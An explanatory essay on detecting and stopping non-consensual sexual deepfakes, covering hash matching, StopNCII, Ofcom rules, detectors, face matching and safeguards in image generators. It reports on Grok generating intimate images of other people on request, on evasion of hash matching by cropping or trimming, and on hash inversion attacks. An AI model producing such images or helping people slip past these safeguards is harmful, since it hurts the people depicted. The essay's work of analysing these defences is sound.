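The European Commission's 2023 report says that PhotoDNA produces a false positive no more than once in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and note that he did not explain how he arrived at it. The same figure appears in a 2008 specification, which required PhotoDNA to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and to recognise at least 99% of the images it was looking for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA meets neither requirement.

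The false-positive rate depends on whether one counts images or pairs of images. At a distance of 150, two of the roughly 200,000 images falsely matched each other. That is about one image in 100,000, far worse than the claimed one in 50 billion. But each image was compared with about 200,000 others, and the rate per pair was one in 20.5 billion, which is close to the claim. A single false match is also too little evidence to rule out a true rate of one in 50 billion pairs.

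At 175 the rate rises to one in 640 million pairs, about 78 times the claimed rate even on this more generous count. The specification refers to images, not pairs, so its wording supports Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. But a rate per image means little unless you know how many pictures each image is compared with, and the Commission's report doesn't seem to give that number.

Earlier research recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, and reported no false positives below 200 and a detection rate above 99%. The new study found a false match at 144, so false positives do occur below 200, at least for faces. Its evidence against the 99% detection rate is weaker, because the images it treated as similar included separate photographs.

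Faces may be an unusually hard test, since most celebrity portraits have a head in the middle and a plain background. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures without people, neither algorithm produced a false match. They had asked organisations with access to child abuse images for an independent evaluation, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. They also did not test adult sexual images. A nude with one person in the centre of the frame is probably more like a portrait than a landscape, which would make the face results relevant, but nobody has measured this.

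Microsoft has not shown that the PhotoDNA results are mistaken. The researchers informed Microsoft and Apple before publication, and they write that their PhotoDNA figures are accurate for the version now in use. Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results. The study didn't test Apple's best-known claim, that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. Apple planned to flag an account only after about 30 matches, so one false match would not have been enough.

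### A billion uploads

The expected number of false matches is the number of uploads times the number of hashes on the platform's list times the false-match rate for each pair.

A platform that checks a billion pictures against a list of a million hashes makes a million billion comparisons. If PhotoDNA's error rate were the same as for the celebrity faces, a threshold of 150 would produce about 49,000 false matches and a threshold of 175 about 1.6 million. The maker claims one error in 50 billion, but does not make clear whether this refers to pairs or uploads. It would mean 20,000 false matches if it refers to pairs, and probably none if it refers to uploads.

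Real copies of listed pictures are rare among uploads, so false matches can outnumber correct ones. If 10,000 of the billion pictures were real copies and the software found three-quarters of them, it would flag 7,500 correct matches along with the 49,000 false ones, so about 87% of the flagged pictures would be false matches.

These numbers are illustrative and probably too pessimistic, because most uploads are not portraits and many contain no people. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider that consistent with their estimates, but it isn't clear that the two rates measure the same thing. They estimated the share of all pictures in a collection that would match another by mistake. Meta's rate more likely describes pictures it had already acted on, and it would miss mistakes that nobody appealed.

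A platform can reduce false matches by lowering the threshold, but then it misses more copies, as PhotoDNA's results at 150 and 175 show. Ofcom notes that the right balance depends on what the platform is looking for. Wrongly reporting someone to the police as a child abuser is far worse than wrongly deleting their holiday photo, and even a temporary suspension can cut someone off from their account and files. People can also alter a picture deliberately to avoid a match, so miss rates for ordinary copies are a best case.

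For these reasons, a person needs to check matches before the platform takes serious action. With child abuse images, a moderator can usually tell from the upload whether the match is plausible, because such an image is illegal whoever posted it. Adult images are harder to check. If the software confuses Joanne's picture with a similar nude that another woman posted of herself, both show a naked adult and neither reveals whether the woman agreed to it. A moderator who could see the listed picture would notice the mistake at once, but one who has only its hash would have little evidence for judging the match.

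## Hash databases that victims can add to

A platform can recognise a repost of Joanne's picture only if the picture's hash is on a list the platform checks. Analysts compile such lists for child abuse images, but with adults they would have to ask the person shown whether she consented. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, therefore lets that person add the hash herself. SWGfL developed it with Meta and launched it in late 2021.

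### One picture's route through StopNCII

Joanne needs the file, so she saves the man's first post to her phone. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, a deepfake qualifies if it shows the user nude or semi-nude and she has access to it. She must submit it herself and be an adult both now and in the picture.

A victim selects the file on StopNCII's website, and software on her phone computes the hash. The picture stays on the phone and only the hash goes to StopNCII. The service uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) says the company supplied a version of PhotoDNA for this purpose about two years earlier.

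StopNCII doesn't ask for Joanne's name. She gets a case number and a PIN, and if she loses them she can no longer check the case or withdraw the hash.

StopNCII then sends the hash to the participating companies, which compare it with users' uploads. If an upload matches, the company reviews it under its own policies and decides whether to remove it. Joanne can follow the case on a dashboard, though updates may take three to five days.

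StopNCII is meant to prevent future uploads. It tells people whose pictures are already online to report them to the platform first, so Joanne still has to file a takedown request for the first post. The stranger's cropped repost needs its own hash, because the original hash may not match an edited picture. She can submit up to 20 hashes at once, but she can't add to a case later, so she will have to open a new one if she finds another variant.

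StopNCII protects videos less well than images because it hashes them with MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that recognises only identical files. Trimming a second from a deepfake video is enough to prevent a match. The service also doesn't work on encrypted messaging. If the man's private group is on an encrypted app, its members can keep forwarding the second picture even if Joanne somehow obtains and hashes it.

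### Services for under-18s

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service called Take It Down, which is separate from the Act of the same name. It covers pictures of people who were under 18 at the time, including AI-generated ones. Parents and other trusted adults can use the service too, according to Meta's *Combating sextortion and intimate image abuse*. As with StopNCII, the picture never leaves the user's device.

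Young people in the UK can instead report a picture through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. IWF analysts judge whether the picture is illegal. If it is, they try to have it removed and can block it before anyone posts it. The IWF's full list, which draws on much more than Report Remove, contains 3,224,085 hashes according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Analysts assessed every image before hashing it, so a platform can trust a match with this list more than a match with an unchecked hash. But a stranger has to look at the picture, which may put some children off.

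| | StopNCII | Take It Down | Report Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults, for pictures of themselves as adults | Anyone shown under 18, or a trusted adult | Under-18s in the UK |
| Does anyone see the picture before hashing? | No | No | Yes, IWF analysts |
| Recent count | 2 million images and 785,000 cases by late 2025 | 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023 | 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 |

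By mid-2026 Report Remove had received more reports of suspected fakes than in all of 2025, and analysts confirmed illegal material in 64% of them, up from 56% the year before. The IWF only began letting children mark a picture as fake in 2025, so the earlier count may not cover a full year. More children may also have heard of the service. IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* credits an awareness campaign for a 77% rise in reports of all kinds. The rise in suspected fakes is probably real, since a larger share of them proved illegal, but the abuse itself may not have doubled.

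### Hashes created and images stopped

The StopNCII figures in the table come from SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, which marked the service's fourth anniversary. The number of images had almost doubled in a year. SWGfL listed 17 participating services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X and Bluesky, as well as pornography companies such as OnlyFans and Aylo, which owns Pornhub.

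The two million figure is the number of images people have hashed, including any that nobody has tried to post. A woman who hashes ten private photographs adds ten to the total, and may well feel safer, even if no platform ever has to block them. SWGfL's announcement doesn't include the number of matches or removals, or the share of the hashed images that are generated.

StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, cites the Revenge Porn Helpline's figures of over 300,000 images removed and a removal rate above 90%. The helpline's staff help victims get pictures taken down, so these figures don't measure how well the database works.

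The most useful public figure on results comes from Microsoft, which tested StopNCII's hashes in its search engine, Bing. It had acted on 268,899 images by August 2024, according to Data Phoenix's *Microsoft will partner with StopNCII*. (Microsoft now dates the pilot from September 2024, but that was probably when it announced the work.) The hashes therefore match large numbers of images in circulation, but the total doesn't separate generated pictures from real ones, and a single picture may account for many matches if it appears on many websites. Removing a picture from search results also doesn't remove it from the site that hosts it.

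Platforms' transparency reports provide little evidence about hash matching. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined seven large platforms and found that only X and Reddit clearly separate NCII from other sexual content in these reports. Reddit received 137,536 reports of NCII in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. X received 76,392 in the second half of 2024. These figures count user reports, so they don't show how many uploads the platforms caught by matching hashes.

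### Do these databases fail against deepfakes?

Harlan and colleagues want every platform to adopt a shared hash database, and Crockett has worked as a consultant to StopNCII. Even so, the limitations they list supply most of a case against relying on such databases for deepfakes:

1. A victim can hash a picture only if she has the file.
2. Many victims of deepfakes don't know that the pictures exist.
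3. Each variant needs its own hash, and a generator can make variants faster than a victim can find them.
4. The services that host most of the abuse don't take part.
5. The databases will therefore stop only a small share of sexual deepfakes.

A victim needs a copy of a deepfake to hash it, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems. Once she has found the first post, she can hash the picture as easily as a woman whose real photograph has leaked. StopNCII accepts a screenshot if she removes any border without cropping the picture itself. This assessment is based on how hashing works and on StopNCII's rules. Nobody seems to have published how many deepfake victims have used the service or what happened to their pictures afterwards.

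It is harder to answer the objection that victims can't hash pictures they don't know about. Joanne has found one of the twenty pictures and a cropped copy of it, but she can't hash the picture in the private group or the eighteen on the man's phone. Some victims whose partners secretly filmed them have the same problem, but deepfake makers normally have pictures that the victim has never seen.

Platforms could help by sharing the hashes of pictures they remove. Meta says it will "soon" begin doing this through StopNCII. If one of Joanne's colleagues reported a fake of her on Instagram and Meta took it down, its hash would go to the other participating companies, which could catch copies even if Joanne had never heard of the picture. The FTC has also asked platforms to consider sharing hashes with StopNCII.

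There are no results from this yet. Meta was promising it in late 2025, and in June 2026 Harlan and colleagues still described it as something Meta would begin. It also requires somebody to report the picture or a platform to find it, and members of a private group who enjoy such pictures have little reason to report them.

Sharing hashes can also spread mistakes. According to Harlan and colleagues, users appealed against 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta later restored 750,000 of the items. If Meta had shared those hashes, other companies might have removed the same lawful pictures. The figures cover all adult nudity, most of it unrelated to NCII, and people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Still, they are a good reason for Meta to wait until the time for appeals has passed before sharing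 a hash, or to withdraw the hash when it restores a picture. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that the risks grow when companies also exchange usernames and web addresses.

The usual answer to the problem of variants is that much of the harm comes from one picture being reposted many times. A maker may generate hundreds of pictures, but strangers spread them by reposting copies. Joanne's picture spread this way, and a database that stopped further reposts would spare her a lot of harm. Bing's figure gives this answer some support because it shows that hashed pictures turn up often, but no published study appears to have measured how much of the circulation of sexual deepfakes consists of copies. Blocking reposts is also a weak defence against a determined abuser. When the man goes back to the tool a month later,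 Joanne's hashes probably won't match the new pictures unless they closely resemble an old one.

SWGfL's list of participants includes several large pornography businesses, so the database reaches well beyond ordinary social media. It doesn't include any site dedicated to deepfakes, which would destroy its own business by joining, or Telegram, where South Korean users exchanged fakes of their classmates. The dating app Bumble joined in December 2022, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025), but three years later it is missing from SWGfL's list, which may be incomplete.

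How much of the abuse this leaves out is unknown. The 2019 count by Ajder et al. is not enough to estimate it, because the count relied on dedicated sites, and nudification tools have since made it common to post fakes of classmates and colleagues elsewhere.

Search engines can partly fill the gap. A fake of Joanne on a deepfake site will do less damage if it doesn't appear when an employer searches for her name. Bing already uses StopNCII's hashes, and in May 2026 Microsoft extended them to Xbox, the free version of Teams and its storage service OneDrive. Google, which has far more users, promised in September 2025 to begin using the hashes "over the next few months" in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*. The Star reported criticism that Google had been slow, and the company was not on SWGfL's list that winter.

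The argument therefore shows that a database can't find pictures that no victim or platform has seen, but databases may still help against reposts. The case for that use is good in principle, though only one outcome figure supports it, and that figure combines real and generated pictures.

### Ofcom's rule

Britain has begun to press companies to take part. In May 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images in its codes of practice. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) includes explicit deepfakes among these images. The recommendation took effect on 30 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) warned that companies using another method would have to prove that it works equally well.

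Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says the evidence suggests hash matching is effective for detecting intimate images shared without consent. That is reasonable for copies of known images, given the tests of PDQ and PhotoDNA. Ofcom also expects a "materially" lower prevalence of this abuse on services that follow its advice. For deepfakes, that reduction depends on how many of the images are copies of known ones.

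The recommendation applies to services where users post or share images, if they fall into one of these groups:

- services at high risk of intimate image abuse that are mainly for pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- large services at medium or high risk.

Large general search engines have a similar duty under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026).

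According to *Illegal Content*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, a company should use a third-party database unless its own is at least as good. Ofcom recommends StopNCII. The company should check existing content as well as new uploads, so a site that joins next year should find copies of Joanne's first picture that people posted this year.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) limits the measure to content that people communicate publicly, so it probably doesn't cover the man's private group. Ofcom plans to concentrate its enforcement on pornography and instant messaging, but on a messaging app the measure presumably covers only public channels and similar spaces. The measure also applies only "where technically feasible", and critics worry that companies will decide for themselves that it isn't feasible.

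The most important clause in the code for deepfakes is that when a company becomes aware of an abusive image that isn't in any database it uses, it should take reasonable steps to get the hash added. Ofcom would then expect every company the measure covers to do the sharing that Meta promises. Joanne might have to report her picture only once, to the platform where she found it, and a woman who didn't know about a fake of herself could benefit from someone else's report.

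#### Checking the matches

Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, so staff can't check that a hash comes from an intimate image or that the person shown submitted it. Someone could hash an unflattering news photograph of himself, or a performer's lawful work. Ofcom deals with this by separating verified hashes, made from images that someone has established are abusive, from unverified ones. Most hashes that victims create are presumably unverified. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform must review it. It may then remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system.

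A reviewer would spot the news photograph immediately. Review would help the performer less, because the reviewer would see a nude and couldn't question the anonymous person who hashed it. Because StopNCII lets people submit hashes anonymously, Joanne doesn't have to identify herself to strangers, but false submissions are also hard to disprove.

If the reviewer finds that a picture isn't abusive, the company should have the hash deleted. With perceptual hashing, it should do so only if the picture's hash is exactly the same as the one in the database. Otherwise the upload may be an innocent picture that resembles an abusive one, and deleting the hash would remove protection from a real victim.

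Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises companies to have people check more matches where they use unverified hashes or accept looser matches, and fewer where the system is reliable and waiting for a moderator would prolong the harm. It doesn't set a fixed share. Companies should also consider how a mistake would harm the person who posted the picture, such as through lost income or a blocked account, and how quickly they could correct it. They should also sample pictures that the system missed, and publishing the results would provide useful data on deepfakes.

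#### Early enforcement and survivors' criticism

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September. By late October it was investigating the providers of two unnamed pornography services and had contacted 25 services it considers high-risk. Several were installing StopNCII's system, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Others had blocked visitors from the UK instead. Blocking keeps the pictures from most of Joanne's colleagues if they live in Britain, but the site still shows them to everybody else. Still, within a few weeks the threat of fines had made some sites that had stayed out of a voluntary scheme either join it or leave the British market.

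Refuge, the domestic abuse charity, welcomed the measure. Two survivors told ITV News that the rule was a start but still left victims to search the internet for evidence of their own abuse (STV News, *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*). Their former partners had raped them while they were unconscious and had taken images of it. Many women in this position don't know that any pictures exist. An Ofcom official replied that a victim would now have to report an image only once. Ofcom also admitted that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be".

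Reporting an image once saves a victim from repeating the same form on a dozen sites, but it doesn't help her find the first copy. The women who made this criticism were talking about real images, but it applies at least as strongly to deepfakes, because the victim may have no reason to suspect that an image exists. The duty to add newly found images to a database partly addresses this problem, provided that moderators and other users report what they see.

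The IWF's older list for child abuse images doesn't depend on victims in this way, because its analysts also look for material. According to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, Ofcom has extended the separate requirement to check for such images to more sites, including pornography services.

### What a stolen hash could reveal

All three services ask users to trust that a hash reveals nothing about the image. NCMEC's website told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues tested that claim on public photographs of celebrities' faces. Using an AI model and modest hardware, they produced approximate pictures from four kinds of hash, including PDQ and PhotoDNA. The pictures often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face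 shape, and some of the background. The researchers judged that PhotoDNA revealed the most.

Hawkes and colleagues' measurements are less alarming than the sample pictures, especially for PDQ. On average, the PDQ hash of a reconstructed picture agreed with the original hash on 54.8% of its bits. Unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance, so this is only a little better than guessing, although Hawkes and colleagues argue that even 50% means half of the picture's features are right. Their best reconstruction from PDQ still differed from its original in about 78 of 256 bits, far too many to count as a match. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA came closer, averaging 61.3%. A simpler algorithm gave much higher scores, but this may be because portraits tend to have the same layout.

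The study still disproves the claim that a hash reveals nothing, and an attacker with better equipment could probably do more. The researchers did not test pictures of bodies, but they cite evidence that similar models handle them just as well. A dishonest employee or a hacker who obtained the list of hashes could try to reconstruct the pictures, and StopNCII sends its hashes to many companies, any of which might leak them. A leak would especially hurt someone who had hashed a picture because a blackmailer was threatening to publish it.

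Hawkes and colleagues therefore advise people to hash a picture only if it is already online or they seriously expect someone to post it soon. That advice conflicts with StopNCII's invitation to act early if you are merely worried about a private photograph. The risk is smaller for Joanne because strangers have already seen the picture she would hash, her face is on her public profile, and the body isn't hers. A blurred reconstruction would tell an attacker almost nothing new, so the likely benefit of blocking reposts easily outweighs the risk. A reconstruction could do more harm to a woman whose intimate photograph has never left her phone.

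The researchers propose reducing the risk for both of them with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find out which items are on both their lists without revealing the rest. A platform would learn the hash of a reported picture only if it already held a matching one. Standard versions are slow when one list has more than a billion entries, as a large platform's would, and the researchers had not yet built one that suits this purpose. They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 about the flaw and offered to share details of their proposal, but received no reply.

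## Detecting sexual deepfakes that no database contains

A month after his first post, the man uses the tool again to make a new picture of Joanne and posts it. No database holds its hash, and it probably differs too much from the earlier pictures to match their hashes. To catch it before anyone reports it, the platform would have to work out from the picture itself whether it is sexual, whether a model generated it, whom it shows and whether that person consented.

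### Is the picture sexual?

A classifier is a model that estimates what a picture shows without comparing it with a list of known images. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and it learns which visual patterns go with each label. It gives each new picture a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. A lower cut-off catches more sexual pictures but also wrongly flags more harmless ones, such as beach photos.

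Classifiers vary widely in how well they identify unsafe images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the output of three classifiers with labels that two people gave 400 generated images, marking them safe or unsafe. The checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and one called Moderation API on 89.2%. "Unsafe" covered more than nudity, so these figures don't show how well the classifiers recognise nudity.

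On a platform that bans nudity, such as Instagram, a good classifier may be all that Joanne needs, because the platform can remove her picture for showing a naked woman without knowing that it is fake or who she is. On X, Reddit and pornography sites, which allow consensual nudity, the classifier only narrows down which images to check.

### Is it generated?

A detector is a classifier trained on real photographs and generated images, which have faint traces of the generator in their fine detail. Singhi and colleagues write that a detector trained on one generator does poorly on images from others, and that resizing or compressing an image destroys the traces.

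*AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested 15 detectors, as their developers had released them, on pictures from modern generators. Most did about as well as chance, and three missed at least 99.8% of the generated pictures. The researchers then retrained six detectors on newer pictures, but these were right only 53% to 66% of the time on a separate collection. One of the six detected 91.6% of the generated pictures but also labelled 86% of the real ones as fake.

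Detection gets harder as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 generated images from 2023 to 2025 and about as many authentic ones. The share of generated images the detectors caught fell over the three years, while the share of authentic images they wrongly flagged stayed fairly stable.

Nudified photographs may be especially hard to detect, because the face and background can come from a real photograph. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), which uses pictures that people circulated as evidence about public events, found that most detectors missed small edits to real photographs. For 37% of its 600 generated or edited images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

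A detector built specifically for nudified photographs seems to do far better. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, reports that one trained on pairs of original and nudified pictures made no mistakes, but the test had only 42 images. The originals also presumably showed people in clothes, so the model may only have learned to tell naked people from dressed ones. A useful test would include real nudes to check whether the model can tell them from nudified pictures.

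#### Watermarks and provenance records

A developer can also mark a picture as generated when its model produces it. One method is a provenance record, a signed note in the file about the picture's origin and edits. Under C2PA, a widely used standard, the record is valid only for that exact file. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that a screenshot or a platform's routine re-encoding strips or invalidates the record.

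The other method is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that detection software can read. Watermarks often survive re-encoding, but the software can also report one where there is none. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the standard detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, wrongly flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. They advise checking for the specific message a watermark should contain, not just for any watermark.

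A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because the tool's maker may never have added one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. Since 2 December 2026 this has included systems that were on the market before August 2026. Large developers have good reason to comply, but the operator of a nudification tool doesn't, since a mark would only make its pictures easier to find. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can often turn the marking off.

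### Did the person consent?

Whether a nude image is abusive depends on what the person shown agreed to, which can't be determined from the pixels. A generated nude may show a woman who doesn't exist, or one who made the picture of herself and wanted to post it, while a real nude may have been leaked.

Seeing how somebody made the picture doesn't establish whether the person in it consented, either. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations on X in which users asked Grok for intimate images and it complied. In 1,469 of them (96%), the user referred to the person in the photo as someone else, and in the other 57 as themselves. The researchers concluded that most of the requests were probably non-consensual, but they couldn't confirm this for any particular request. A user might have had a partner's permission, or might have pretended to be the woman in the photo.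 A platform that receives only the finished picture of Joanne has even less evidence, because it can't see the request.

### A worked example

Suppose someone nevertheless built a detector that catches 95% of sexual deepfakes and wrongly flags only 1% of consensual pictures, which is much better than the detectors in the recent tests. Suppose also that a platform that allows nudity runs it on ten million sexual pictures, of which one in a thousand is a sexual deepfake.

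| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sexual deepfakes | 9,500 | 500 |
| 9,990,000 consensual pictures | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The detector flags 109,400 pictures, and about 91% of them are consensual. If the platform deleted every flagged picture, it would remove more than ten lawful pictures for every deepfake. Moderators can't easily sort them, because they are no better than the software at identifying consent from a picture.

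The result depends heavily on how common the abuse is. If one picture in ten were a deepfake, the same detector would be right about 91% of the time. But a site with that much abuse probably welcomes it, so its owner won't install a detector.

### Why this works better for children

Sexual images of real children are illegal regardless of consent, and in Britain realistic sexual images of invented children are illegal too. If a classifier flags a picture as a sexual image of a child and a moderator agrees, the platform can remove and report it without establishing consent.

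Serious mistakes are still possible. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor and Google had flagged the pictures. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account. Classifiers also have to estimate age, which is difficult with a 17-year-old or an adult who looks young. Outsiders can hardly measure how often classifiers are wrong, because for most people it is a crime to possess the pictures needed for a test.

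Knowing whether a child abuse image is generated also helps police find real children who may be in danger. In August 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) announced that Google now tags pictures that are likely to be wholly or partly generated when it reports them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. In 30 days Google tagged about 50,000 files, roughly 6% of those it analysed. About 11% of its 53,000 reports contained at least one tagged file.

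Google sensibly says the tag is not a final finding, but it gave no error rate. The 50,000 tagged files were 6% of the total, so Google analysed about 830,000. If the software wrongly tagged 1% of the real photographs, nearly 8,000 of the tags would be wrong. Investigators who leave tagged files until last could then overlook a child who needs help. Even a correctly tagged file can have a real victim, because a nudified photo of a schoolgirl is only partly generated.

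#### Ofcom's rules for unseen images

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to look for child sexual abuse material that nobody has hashed. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), the duty covers only content that users share publicly. The Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom's codes recommend software that analyses private communications.

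The duty is part of a new code on "unknown content", which DCMS, the government department for digital and media policy, includes in draft in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to the minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). Martin expects that to happen in February 2027.

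If Joanne were 15, a large platform would therefore have to look for the man's new picture once he posted it publicly. Because she is 34, only the hash matching that Ofcom recommended in May applies, and that will probably miss the picture. Ofcom said in November that it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for child abuse images. It dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, and it will consult in spring 2027 on extending automated detection to other harms. These could include intimate images of adults, but Ofcom would first have to deal with the problem of consent.

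In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, a lawyer's critique of the original proposal, Smith (2025) objected that Ofcom described how companies should assess their technology but set no concrete parameters for how it should operate. Human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear. If the final code also leaves the cut-off to each company, each will decide how many family photographs it is willing to flag by mistake. That is a lot of discretion, given that platforms must also permanently ban adults whom they find sharing child abuse images, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report a picture that someone sent them.

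### Matching faces

Face matching is the only approach that could find new deepfakes of an adult. The man's pictures may differ in pose, body and background, but they all show Joanne's face, because nobody would recognise her without it. A neural network turns a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A platform could store Joanne's template and compare it with every face in newly uploaded sexual images.

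This would also get around the problem of consent. When Joanne enrols, she can state that she has never agreed to any sexual image of herself being online, and the platform can treat every match as abusive unless the person who posted it shows otherwise. A performer who sells nudes couldn't make that statement, but she could go through the matches herself and pick out the fakes.

Similar schemes already exist for other purposes. In October 2025 YouTube began to offer likeness detection, at first to creators in its partner programme. They provide a government ID and a short video of their face, and YouTube shows them videos in which that face seems to appear, which they can ask to have removed. The results may include genuine clips, because a face match doesn't show whether a video was generated. YouTube bans pornography, so the scheme is mainly useful against fake endorsements and other impersonation.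 Meta compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, and says it deletes the facial data immediately afterwards.

StopNCII asks for much less. It never receives Joanne's face, which is one reason why it can't recognise her in a new picture.

Nobody knows how accurately face matching would work on sexual deepfakes. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) calls measuring identifiability an open problem, especially when the face is partly hidden. It cites a study of six synthetic face recognition systems that found generated faces could resemble real people in the training data closely enough to count as a match. A picture of an invented woman might therefore match a real woman who has enrolled.

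False matches also grow with the number of people enrolled. Suppose the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If a million people enrol, each new face will wrongly match one of them on average, whereas if a thousand enrol, only about one new face in a thousand will produce a false match. Face matching therefore looks more practical as a service for people already targeted, like Joanne, than as protection for everyone.

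The main objection concerns privacy. A victim has to trust a company with a template of her face, which she can't change after a leak as she could a password. The platform also has to scan the faces of people who never enrolled, because it can't tell who is in a picture without checking. On a pornography site these are mostly performers, many of whom work under false names and have good reason to fear a system that can identify them. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, after paying $650 million to settle a lawsuit in Illinois over its use of people's faces without consent.

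Supporters can reply that the system needs to store templates only for people who ask for it. It can delete every other template as soon as the comparison fails, and scan only pictures that a classifier has already marked as sexual. Joanne also gives up little secrecy, since anyone can already compute a template from her public profile photo. This reply works well for her but is less reassuring for the performers, who must trust that the platform deletes their data and that nobody will later use the system to look for them. An independent body that held the templates and let outsiders inspect the deletion would reduce that risk, though it would also attract hackers.

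Whoever runs the scheme would also have to check the identity of anyone who enrols a photograph. Otherwise, a stalker could enrol a photograph of a woman and receive a list of sexual pictures of her.

### Encrypted services

None of these techniques can run on the servers of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. The sender's phone scrambles the picture and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it, so the company has no readable picture to classify or compare. If the man's private group uses such a service, the company can't see the second picture.

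The alternative is client-side scanning, in which software checks a picture on the user's device before it is encrypted. Supporters argue that there is no other way to find abuse images on these services. ECLAG (2025), a coalition that campaigns for European rules against child sexual abuse, says that two-thirds of children who received sexually explicit material online received it through private messages. It also says that detection compatible with encryption already exists, and compares it to antivirus software.

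Unlike a virus scanner, which protects the phone's owner, this software would report the owner to somebody else. Security researchers and privacy campaigners argue that scanning on the device undermines the privacy encryption is meant to provide, and that a government could later add other material to the search. Apple planned to scan iCloud photos this way but abandoned the plan.

Ofcom said in November that it has no power under the Act to regulate devices. For encrypted chats, its guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have identified. Ofcom concedes that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The IWF welcomed the guidance in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), but said there was more to do. The method could find a group that advertises what it trades, but not one with an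 innocent name.

Ofcom has a stronger power under section 121 of the Act, which lets it order a company to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The accuracy standards for that software came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom hasn't announced that any tool meets them. Even if a tool did, an order to look for images of children would not require the service to search for pictures of Joanne.

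## Safeguards in image generators run by their developers

An encrypted messaging service can't check the second picture of Joanne, but a company whose own model made it could have. Many image generators are hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, so the developer can check the request, the uploaded photo and the result before sending anything back. Suppose Joanne's acquaintance had asked a hosted general-purpose chatbot to remove her clothes in her wedding photo. If any of those checks had led the developer to refuse, there would have been no picture to post, crop, report or hash.

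### One request through a hosted model

The first check usually covers only the text. A list of banned terms, or a classifier trained on abusive requests, would catch a blunt instruction like the man's before the image model runs. But neither has access to the photo, so neither can distinguish a request to undress a woman from a request to undress a statue. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* points out that a request to change someone's clothes or pose may look harmless until one knows whose photo it applies to.

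Other software checks the uploaded photo. Hash matching can show whether it is a known child abuse image, which Joanne's isn't. Classifiers can estimate whether it shows a real person and whether that person looks under 18. They can't tell whether the man has uploaded a photo of a consenting partner or of an acquaintance, but this matters less to a developer than to a platform that has to judge finished nudes. A developer can refuse every sexual edit of a real person's photo without checking consent, although this also turns away the few users who have permission.

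In a chatbot, a language model often processes the request and the photo together before image generation starts, and developers train it to decline abusive requests. It also has access to the earlier conversation, so it can recognise an abusive series of edits even if each edit would look innocent alone. However, it may accept a request that it refused a minute earlier.

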